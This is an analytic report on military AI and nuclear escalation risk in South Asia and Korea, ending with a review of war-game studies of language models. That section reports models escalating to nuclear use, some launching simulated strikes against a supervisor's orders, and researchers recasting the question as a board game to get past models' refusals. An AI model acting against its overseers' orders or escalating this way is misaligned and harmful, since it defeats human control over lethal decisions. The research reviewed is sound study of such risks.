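The figure could also be lower in another war. Engineers modified the electronic intelligence application during the fighting, "in record time", so they can't have had long to test it. South Asian Voices warns that old records may point to places a unit has left. Rocket, artillery and missile units can also look alike to sensors. The method should work worst on crews that keep radio silence, which a nuclear missile unit would have strong reason to do.

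Sahni said that a human stayed in the loop. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he also said the tools were meant for all of India's borders and were not aimed at any particular country. The software might well transfer to the Chinese border, but 26 years of Pakistani radio traffic would not help there.

India's claims about AI in air defence are weaker. *Akashteer*, a Press Information Bureau publicity document about the army's air-defence network, says the system stopped "every inbound projectile", but Indian officials had acknowledged limited damage at four sites on 10 May. An officer who supervised the system also claimed 100% accuracy in *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025), but he is hardly an independent witness, since he used nearly the same phrases as the government document.

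The government document describes Akashteer as "automated" and does not mention AI. The label "AI-driven war-cloud" comes from a post by the state radio's news service, which Inc42 quotes. The trade magazine DefStrat says the air force's own command network assigned threats and suggested interceptors during the fighting. That would make that network a decision-support system, though not necessarily one that uses AI. India's air defences seem to have worked well against drones, whether or not they used AI.

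### Pakistan's linked aircraft and missiles

The air battle of 7 May lasted about an hour and involved some 110 aircraft, according to estimates in Dawn. Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters and long-range PL-15 missiles. American officials told Reuters that a J-10C had shot down at least one Rafale.

A Chinese trade newspaper described the method as "locked by A, launched by B, guided by C", according to Nukta's *How Pakistan's 'ABC' combat system outsmarted the Indian Air Force*. One radar finds the target, a fighter elsewhere fires at it, and a third aircraft or radar sends course corrections to the missile in flight. The Indian pilot may get little warning, because the fighter that fires does not need to point its radar at him. The Modern War Institute at West Point raises the possibility that a Swedish-built Saab 2000 radar aircraft guided the missiles, so not all the equipment was necessarily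 Chinese.

None of this requires AI, and militaries have used data links to guide missiles for decades. The analyst Michael Dahm, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Biggest News from India-Pakistan Air Battle*, thinks the battle may turn out to have been about how well each side had integrated its systems. The Chinese radars may contain some machine learning, and Pakistan's air force has been working on AI for jamming. Pakistan says it carried out a successful electronic attack that day. India disputes this, and the claim does not show that AI was involved.

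India's most damaging mistake may have been an intelligence failure. Shah and Patel (2025), in *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, report that India misjudged the range of the Chinese PL-15 missile. Its pilots thought they were safe at about 150 km, while Pakistani officials say the missile was fired from about 200 km away, according to The Aviationist (2025). Dahm had given a similar range for the export version, 80 nautical miles (148 km). The Indian Air Force denies that any PL-15 hit its target. Ground-based missiles or friendly fire could explain some of the losses.

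India's deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, accused China of giving Pakistan live information during the fighting. He offered no evidence, and Pakistan denies the accusation. In May 2026, Chinese state television interviewed engineers who had given Pakistan's air force technical support on site (Choi and Zhang, *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India*). The interviews confirm that China provided technical support, but not that it gave Pakistan live information.

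### Fakes, old footage and a missing recording

People in both countries saw many false reports, only some of them made with AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts and found many that reused old footage or presented video game clips as combat. Only 73 of the posts carried a Community Note, the correction that users of X can add. The EBU's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* reports that a supposed video of the Indian strike on Bahawalpur had appeared in October 2023 as footage of Gaza.

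The best-documented deepfake shows Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* reports that several Indian accounts began sharing the clip after he gave a news conference on 8 May, and treats the clip as a doctored version of that conference. *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025) instead traces the footage to a December 2024 briefing with the same journalists and background. The forensic expert Hany Farid confirmed that AI had generated the voice.

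The most alarming example is an unconfirmed report of a fake recording in which a senior Pakistani commander declares a nuclear alert. Nazir and Imtiaz wrote in June 2026 that it had circulated on 10 May and spread faster than intelligence services could check it. Their source is a July 2025 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, which neither names the commander nor links to the recording. No fact-checker appears to have examined such a clip, although several examined far less serious ones that week. The recording may have existed, but it is too poorly documented to use as evidence.

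Two other nuclear-themed fakes certainly existed, but they came too late to affect the fighting. One was a forged Pakistani government memo about a radiation leak, dated 13 May, three days after the ceasefire. Alt News and Soch Fact Check, an Indian and a Pakistani fact-checker, both point to posts on X from that day, and Pakistan's government disowned the memo on 14 May. The other was a deepfake video of Trump warning of nuclear conflict. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* traced the pictures to September 2020, but the fake Trump accuses India of breaking the ceasefire, so the clip must have been made after the ceasefire began.

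There is no public evidence that a commander on either side acted on AI disinformation in May 2025. SIPRI researchers nevertheless think it "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one, according to The Tribune. That might happen in a longer war, especially if television channels repeated a fake before anyone could check it. Pakistan did not need AI to deny its drone attacks, and that official denial probably did more harm, since it made India's reply look like fresh aggression.

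### A missile near the wrong building

The strike on Nur Khan could have led to inadvertent escalation. The airbase is just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters analysis in BusinessWorld. An Indian officer said the target was an operations command centre at the base.

The airbase and the nuclear headquarters are 1.6 km apart, so from a launch point 300 km away their directions differ by at most 0.3 degrees. If a missile approached at about 1 km per second, the difference would still be only about three degrees when it was 30 km away, with 30 seconds left. A Pakistani radar operator could not tell in time which place India meant to hit. Faster software would not help much, because the missile's path would not yet reveal its target.

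Suppose Pakistani officers then conclude that India is attacking their nuclear command. They might move nuclear weapons out of storage and send short-range Nasr missiles towards the border. Indian software for tracking Pakistani units detects a new missile battery but cannot distinguish nuclear Nasrs from conventional Fatahs. An Indian officer, with a few minutes before the battery moves again, approves a strike. Pakistan loses nuclear missiles soon after an apparent attack on its nuclear headquarters, and its leaders have to decide whether to use the rest before India finds them. People make every decision in this scenario, and the only AI involved belongs to India's conventional forces.

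Only the beginning of the chain is known to have happened. India hit Nur Khan, and Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command system next. An article in Foreign Policy In Focus claimed that rapid detection had shortened the time between observation and response in at least one phase of the crisis, but it identifies neither the phase nor a source.

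Even the order of events that night is disputed. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". But Indian officials said Pakistani missile attacks began after 1:40 a.m., and India struck Nur Khan at about 3:00 a.m. (both Indian time). If the Indian times are right, Pakistan's missiles came first. Clary doubts that either side could have been sure "whose turn it was".

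### Why it stopped

India did not launch the kind of invasion that Pakistan built the Nasr, a short-range nuclear-capable missile, to stop. No ground forces exchanged fire south of Kashmir, and neither air force is known to have sent piloted aircraft across the border. Pakistan could also respond to Indian missiles with conventional missiles. If Pakistan still stored its nuclear weapons in parts, as a former official said in 2013, its leaders could not have fired them within minutes.

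Diplomacy gave both governments a way to end the conflict. Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, early on 10 May, before Pakistan could have properly assessed what its missiles had hit. Pakistan's leaders may have believed they had done serious damage and could now stop. If so, bad information helped end the fighting. Pakistan's director of military operations first tried the hotline to his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time, and got through at 1:15 p.m. India could have continued, but seems to have decided that more strikes were not worth the risk.

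To explain how the conflict ended, *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British research organisation BASIC, draws on the older idea that in past crises each side has trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. The May 2025 crisis fits that explanation because both governments could tell their publics that they had won.

Trump has said the conflict "would have been a nuclear war" without American efforts. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, grants that he "had a point", while India denies that it needed a mediator. American pressure clearly helped, but both sides had begun to show restraint before Vance called.

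### What the governments did next

Three months after the conflict, India announced its Sudarshan Chakra missile shield and Pakistan announced its Army Rocket Force. South Asian Voices reports that the Indian military also adopted a plan to bring AI tools into its operations over the following year. In October 2025, Sahni expected the army to have its own large language model working within six months.

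After the conflict, Pakistan moved closer to China, its main arms supplier. In September 2025 President Asif Ali Zardari toured the Chengdu complex that makes the J-10C, according to the Presidency of Pakistan's *President Zardari Makes Historic First Visit by a Foreign Leader* (2025). By May 2026 Chinese state television had shown what looked like an export version of the J-35, the stealth fighter that China has offered Pakistan, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026).

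The fighting tested Chinese weapons in combat and advertised them to buyers. China's air force chief went to Pakistan in July 2025 to discuss how Pakistan had linked its Chinese equipment to fight the Rafale, two Pakistani officials told Reuters. The J-10C's manufacturer increased its revenue by 15.8% in 2025, to about $11 billion, according to The News' *Chinese fighter jet maker's sales surge following Pakistan-India conflict* (2026). Little of that increase can be a result of the conflict, though, because aircraft orders take years to fill and the company also supplies China's own air force.

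The United States gained information about how Chinese weapons perform in combat. Its own project to link sensors and weapons across the military services was official policy by 2022, so it was not a response to Pakistan's success. Little public evidence suggests that the four-day conflict changed US weapons purchases.

The conflict explains the timing of the Indian and Pakistani changes better than the US–China rivalry does. India's radio records go back to about 1999, the year of the Kargil war, and Indian officers say their air defences drew on lessons from Ukraine and from the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The rivalry had more influence on what Pakistan could buy. China presumably developed the J-10C and PL-15 with stronger opponents than India in mind, and Pakistan would have had fewer good options without them.

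The United States reportedly used AI tools in its war with Iran, where it struck 2,000 targets in the first four days. This newer example might encourage India and Pakistan to imitate it. South Asian Voices expects both countries to continue adopting AI for military operations. If either copies the American system, the American influence will be fairly direct, though its reason for copying will still be the threat from the other's army.

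The conflict has in turn influenced the rivalry over Taiwan. In *A Preliminary Study on China's Military Assistance to Pakistan*, two Taiwanese naval officers, 莊 and 劉, warn that China could use the same linked aircraft and missiles in the Taiwan Strait. They want Taiwan to connect its own sensors better before that happens.

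## The Korean Peninsula: a rivalry with other drivers

North and South Korea fought a war from 1950 to 1953 and never signed a peace treaty. Both are now adopting military AI, at about the same time as India and Pakistan. But neither Korea treats China as its main enemy, so the chain of threats that Das describes in South Asia does not obviously apply here. If the Koreas are adopting military AI anyway, something other than the US–China rivalry may be driving its adoption in South Asia too. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States has troops in South Korea and has promised to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

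### An order prepared in advance

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law that gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. But if a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance.

The wording suggests a machine like Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, but North Korea's arrangement is probably simpler. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Perimeter as a precedent and suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea is certainly weaker than its enemies. However, *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published on 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on North Korea, describes an order that Kim would prepare in advance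 for officers to carry out if he feared an attack was about to remove him. The law also provides for a command organisation to assist him from decision to execution, so people would still be involved, and the arrangement needs working radios and loyal officers but no AI.

The provision is meant to make killing Kim pointless. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed strikes on North Korea's leaders, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* explains the provision as a way to deter such strikes.

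In May 2026 South Korea released the text of the North's revised constitution. Article 89 lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably just makes public an existing plan, which it traces to the 2022 law, although an earlier 38 North study had found nothing in that law about passing launch authority to a successor. Fox News reported a new requirement for an automatic strike, but the sentence it quotes nearly matches one in the 2022 law and does not appear in the published translation of Article 89.

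Delegation would make retaliation more certain. Suppose an enemy has an 80% chance of cutting off any one command post. If only Kim's post can order a launch, the enemy has an 80% chance of preventing retaliation. If three posts can each order a launch, and the attacks on them succeed or fail independently, the enemy's chance falls to about 51%. But then three groups of officers could start a nuclear war by mistake, and Kim would have to trust generals whom he replaces unusually often.

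### Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons. Under a plan called Kill Chain, it would use conventional weapons to destroy North Korea's nuclear missiles before they could be launched. Under a companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would strike the North's leaders. It would also use missile defences to try to intercept any missiles the North launched.

When South Korean officials described Kill Chain in 2013, they allowed one minute to detect a target, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. Software that detected and identified targets instantly would save only two of those 30 minutes.

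Between December 2023 and November 2025, South Korea launched five military reconnaissance satellites, which together can photograph a site in North Korea about every two hours. In that time, a missile launcher driving at 40 km/h could move anywhere within an area of about 20,000 km², a sixth of North Korea, so South Korea also depends on aircraft and American sensors. Its defence ministry's March 2023 plan, Defense Innovation 4.0, calls for AI in border surveillance, command decisions and uncrewed weapons. The plan does not show that South Korea already relies on AI to judge whether the North is about to launch.

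That judgement would be hard for software, even with many examples to learn from. North Korea fires missiles often. On 29 October 2026 the South Korean military detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles, the North's first ballistic launches in 17 days, according to ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026). A program could learn from such launches what the preparations look like, but every example would be a test or a drill. It might therefore predict launches very well and still be unable to distinguish a test into the sea from an attack on Seoul.

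North Korea's law also allows it to use nuclear weapons first if an attack on "important strategic objects" seems imminent. Each side therefore plans to strike when it thinks the other is about to. If South Korean software mistook a drill for an attack and South Korea's air force prepared to respond, North Korean officers could correctly report that a strike was coming.

South Korea also plans with the United States through the Nuclear Consultative Group, which the two governments set up in April 2023. In July 2024 they agreed on guidelines that cover how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. The US president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but might use South Korean data that software had already sorted. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) argues that the allies are still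 preparing too little for a limited North Korean nuclear attack. North Korea considers their preparations excessive, and in September 2026 it warned that growing US–South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*).

### When headquarters goes silent

The faster an enemy can find Kim, the less time he has to give orders himself, and the more North Korea's response depends on the plan he left behind. AI could speed up the search by matching intercepted calls, vehicle movements and old records, much as the Indian army says it did with Pakistani radios.

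The recent war with Iran gave Kim an example to study. Bennett writes in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026) that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, and that American and Israeli forces had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. They killed many senior figures, but the government survived. Bennett expects that intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be that good, so he doubts the American promise to end Kim's regime if it launches a nuclear attack. Even if Kim agrees, he could still worry about being killed early in a war that his government survives.

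Under the 2022 law, someone has to judge when the command system is in danger. Suppose that during a war a missile unit loses contact with headquarters 20 times because of jamming or broken cables, and once because an attack has destroyed the headquarters. A commander with orders to fire the first time contact is lost would probably start a nuclear war because of jamming or a broken cable. Waiting for a second sign of an attack would prevent most such mistakes, but it would also give South Korea time to find the launcher.

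North Korea has few ways to check what has happened. Its satellite launch in May 2024 failed, and it had not tried to launch another reconnaissance satellite by its party congress in February 2026, according to 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea's Ninth Party Congress* (2026). South Korean aircraft might also bomb a bunker that directs artillery fire at Seoul without knowing that nuclear orders pass through it.

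If Kim doubts that his officers could carry out the plan under attack, he faces a "use them or lose them" incentive, which is inherent in the arrangement, according to the 2022 study. AI that made him fear for his life would strengthen that incentive.

### What North Korea has shown

Most claims about North Korean military AI come from state media. In March 2025 Kim watched tests of suicide drones, which crash into their targets. The state news agency said they were fitted with "new artificial intelligence" (SpaceWar). *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (Sobhan, 2025) quotes him as saying that uncrewed equipment and AI should be "top-prioritized". After more tests that September, he ordered rapid work on AI (OECD, *North Korea Tests AI-Enabled Attack Drones, Orders Rapid AI Development*, 2025). In October 2026 he attended what South Korea's government called the North's first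 exhibition devoted entirely to drones. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) reports that he called for "absolute superiority" in the technology.

Pictures of a drone hitting a target do not show whether software or a pilot steered it. Bennett told The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* that the drones may have used both. North Korea's claim to have some AI is still plausible. The Human Rights Foundation reports that South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy studied recent papers from North Korean universities and concluded that North Korea probably has working software for visual tracking, built on older chips. Following a tank in a camera image takes far less computing power than running a large language model.

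The North Korean claim about AI that matters most for nuclear weapons came in February 2026, when Kim received 50 new launchers for 600 mm rockets, which are in effect short-range ballistic missiles. He said they could carry nuclear warheads and used AI to improve accuracy. In a January test the rockets flew about 350 km and stayed below 80 km, which may be low enough to pass beneath some of the interceptors in South Korea. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) could not confirm the features North Korea claimed. Accurate guidance does not require machine learning in any case, since cruise missiles were comparing the ground below with stored maps decades ago.

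Each of the 50 launchers has five tubes, so together they could fire 250 rockets at once. Kristensen and Korda put North Korea's stockpile at 60 warheads in January, while *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 for July. Most of the rockets would therefore have to be conventional, but a South Korean officer could not tell which launchers held the nuclear ones.

The party congress also set military goals for 2026 to 2030, including "AI unmanned attack complexes", which probably means drones. It discussed a nuclear command system known as the "nuclear trigger", too. Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The Ninth WPK Congress* (2026) describes the system as designed for automated and prompt responses, but "automated" could refer to orders prepared in advance. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a 2022 North Korean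 study that used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions over many rounds, to arrange fuel in a nuclear reactor. The same survey mentions work on war games, which is closer to military planning, but neither project brings AI close to a launch decision.

### Russian help and Chinese co-authors

Russia and North Korea agreed in their June 2024 treaty to cooperate on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. A year later, the head of an AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia, and that UN sanctions were a serious obstacle (The Moscow Times, 2025).

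Russia's best-supported contribution is the experience North Korean soldiers have gained since they began fighting for it in late 2024, which has probably taught them a good deal about drones. The evidence that Russia has handed over AI is weaker. Hong Min, an analyst at a South Korean government institute, told The Korea Daily that better optical guidance and autonomous attack in North Korean drones were signs of Russian collaboration. He may be right, but he inferred this from the drones' features. A radar aircraft that Kim inspected in March 2025 appears to be a converted Russian Il-76, but North Korea's state airline already owned planes of that type.

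China is North Korea's most frequent research partner. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted roughly 70 joint publications, some directly about AI. Several of the Chinese universities are on an American trade blacklist because of their links with China's military, according to *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. But the analyst who made the count saw "no indication" that such work had led directly to military uses. Scholars at a South Korean university and an American university had also each published an AI paper with North Koreans, so a joint paper is weak evidence of government policy.

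### Kill Chain, Ukraine and the missing conscripts

The Korean conflict explains the 2022 law well. South Korea had been working on Kill Chain for about a decade, and President Yoon Suk-yeol was strengthening it. North Korea passed the law four months after he took office in May 2022. Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. He could have been using South Korea as an excuse, but the law's automatic provision is a direct response to a plan to kill leaders and would make little sense as a response to competition between Washington and Beijing.

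The war in Ukraine had more influence on the drones, though it did not start the programme. Kim had put uncrewed aircraft on his weapons list in January 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion. By February 2026 North Korea had achieved only part of that list, according to Reuters' *North Korea's new Congress to reset arms goals* (2026). North Korea first tested AI drones a few months after its troops arrived in Russia. That was too little time to design a new aircraft from their experience, but enough to fit better cameras and software to an existing one. Without the war, North Korea would probably still have built drones, but more slowly and with less practical knowledge.

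South Korea has its own reason for adopting AI, a shortage of young men. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, mainly because of low birth rates. Cameras replace soldiers who would otherwise have to watch a fence. South Korea was testing an automated sentry gun at the border in 2010, seven years before the United States made great-power competition its official policy.

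The US–China rivalry matters more because it gives China a reason to tolerate North Korea's conduct. Han writes that Beijing sees the North's arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. Less monitoring means North Korea can buy chips with less risk of exposure. Even in this case, Russia did more than China, and it needed supplies for its war in Ukraine.

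### A different route

The next table compares the four channels of spillover in the two regions.

| Channel | India and Pakistan | North and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a threat | China's build-up gives India another reason to arm, and Pakistan responds to India | The Koreas arm against each other, and the North also arms against the United States |
| Supply of technology | Chinese weapons for Pakistan; American data and drones for India | Russian experience and possibly technology for the North; American support for the South |
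| Imitation | American and Chinese AI organisations; the war in Ukraine | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| Rules or their absence | No clear case | Weaker monitoring of UN sanctions |

Neither Korea stands between two nuclear-armed rivals, as India does, so neither can pass on the effects of the US–China rivalry as India can. This counts against the idea that great-power rivalry spreads the same way everywhere. It also weakens an argument about South Asia that relies on timing. India and Pakistan adopted military AI while the United States and China were competing over it, but so did the two Koreas, mostly for their own reasons. All four countries could observe the war in Ukraine and use cheap commercial software, which could explain the shared timing.

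Korea could still resemble South Asia in one way. The United States is a rival of both China and North Korea, so sensors and software it develops to find Chinese launchers could also find North Korean ones. Kim would then be responding, perhaps without knowing it, to something Washington had built because of China. The best candidate so far for such a response is a new goal from the 2026 party congress, "special assets" for attacking enemy satellites, which was not a priority in the 2021 plan. American satellites are an obvious target. But South Korea had finished launching its own five reconnaissance satellites three months before the congress, so a response to South Korea fits the dates just as well.

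## Experiments on AI advice in simulated crises

A decision-support system can make a crisis more dangerous if it recommends force too readily and officers follow its advice. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately. Some experiments put large language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Others measure how people react to a machine's advice on a simple military task.

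### The war games of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each game, the same model ran all eight countries, choosing each day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in all.

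The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. None of the models de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without the final training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. Companies do not normally sell models in that state, but users can remove the safety training from some models.

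The design probably encouraged some of this conflict, because the researchers gave several countries the goal of overturning the existing order. The study also had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with language models in a simulated US–China crisis near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, advising an American president. By the second of the game's two moves, an AI-enabled weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews. Three OpenAI models played the same game 80 times in each set-up, generating a discussion among six imaginary advisers before choosing a response.

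The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Not all the differences were towards aggression, since all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

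The simulated advisers hardly argued. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their recommendations. A president who used such a model to hear a range of opinions would get the same opinion from each simulated adviser.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

Later models have behaved in similar ways. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

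*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed nuclear experiment. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

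At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. A country reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a random accident built into the rules made a move more extreme than the one the model chose. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

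GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. The deadline also limited the time to win the contest, not the time to answer an attack. The closest real parallel would be a Pakistani government about to lose a conventional war, rather than one with a missile six minutes away.

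The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. The further a country's action exceeded its opponent's on the scale of force, the more territory it gained, and it won outright once it had gained enough. The number of deaths did not affect who won. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore have been playing the game well, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government to do. The same rules penalized concessions, which may be why no model offered any.

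### When the country is India or Pakistan

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and colleagues, includes five crises, one of which is a border dispute between Pakistan and India. The study measured how much a model's written advice changed between attempts. It did not test whether the advice would lead to nuclear war.

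The best evidence on South Asia comes from a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and inserted the names of different countries. They put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

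The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 19.9% of the time when advising Pakistan, second only to North Korea at 31.1%. The rate was lowest for the United States, at about 10%, followed by Israel and India. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because Pakistan's real doctrine threatens early nuclear use. National policies did appear in some models' explanations of their answers. But the scenarios are generic and leave out Kashmir and past crises, so the 19.9% does not estimate what would happen in a conflict with India. Still, if an Indian analyst asked such a model what Pakistan would do next, the model might predict a nuclear threat too readily, and India might prepare for one, though the researchers did not test models as forecasters.

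The answers also varied between attempts. All five attempts agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% only some attempts produced a nuclear option. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a particular crisis, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but a staff that asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Somebody who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

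Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so consistency alone does not make a model safe.

### How much the prompt matters

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a game where only their own country had nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Each model played three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each. Five models launched in most runs regardless of language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

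Touchent found an even larger effect from a smaller change, an added instruction to do all the reasoning in English. Although the prompt was already in English, this instruction raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent did not test Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, so the study does not show how the same models would advise staff working in those languages.

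Three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare designs.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Crisis between two nuclear powers, no deadline | 17% of games |
| The same kind of crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and position |
| One multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

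Part of the gap comes from whether researchers count turns or games. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 26% of 15-turn games. The rest must come from differences in the rules, the stakes and the wording. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Models may act as they do partly because nothing real is at stake.

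A model's sensitivity to wording can also be used to reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral, running ten games for each change. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Turning down the setting that controls randomness cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

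That conclusion is too strong for one small model in one scenario, and even the improved versions became more aggressive as the game went on. The experiment does show that users have a good deal of control over the advice. A government could make its software more cautious or, as in Touchent's prompt, tell it to win. Reducing randomness also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, even when that answer is bad.

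### How far people defer

These models did not have to convince anyone, but in a real crisis their advice would pass through analysts, staff officers and ministers, who might ignore it. The experiments with human participants measure how likely people are to change their minds.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Participants made a first judgement, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI trusted the algorithm slightly too little. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to the right level of trust.

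In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may be the reason, but the study does not prove this. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, in return for a little course credit, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey also took only about 12 minutes and did not recreate the stress of deciding during a real attack.

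Distrusting an automated system can be as deadly as deferring to it. In 1988 the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot accidents of 2003 were closer to the opposite failure, with crews following an automated system that was wrong.

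Reliable software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors from over-relying on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the Indian army's targeting software really was 94% accurate in May 2025, its operators had good reason to stop checking it, and would then have been likely to miss the 6% of cases it got wrong.

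None of these studies gave a model's advice to serving officers in a simulated nuclear crisis and measured what the officers did with it. Jensen and colleagues list the interaction between people and models as a subject for future work. Without that experiment, it is unknown how much of the aggression in the war games would carry over into decisions made through a real chain of command.

### What a buyer can use

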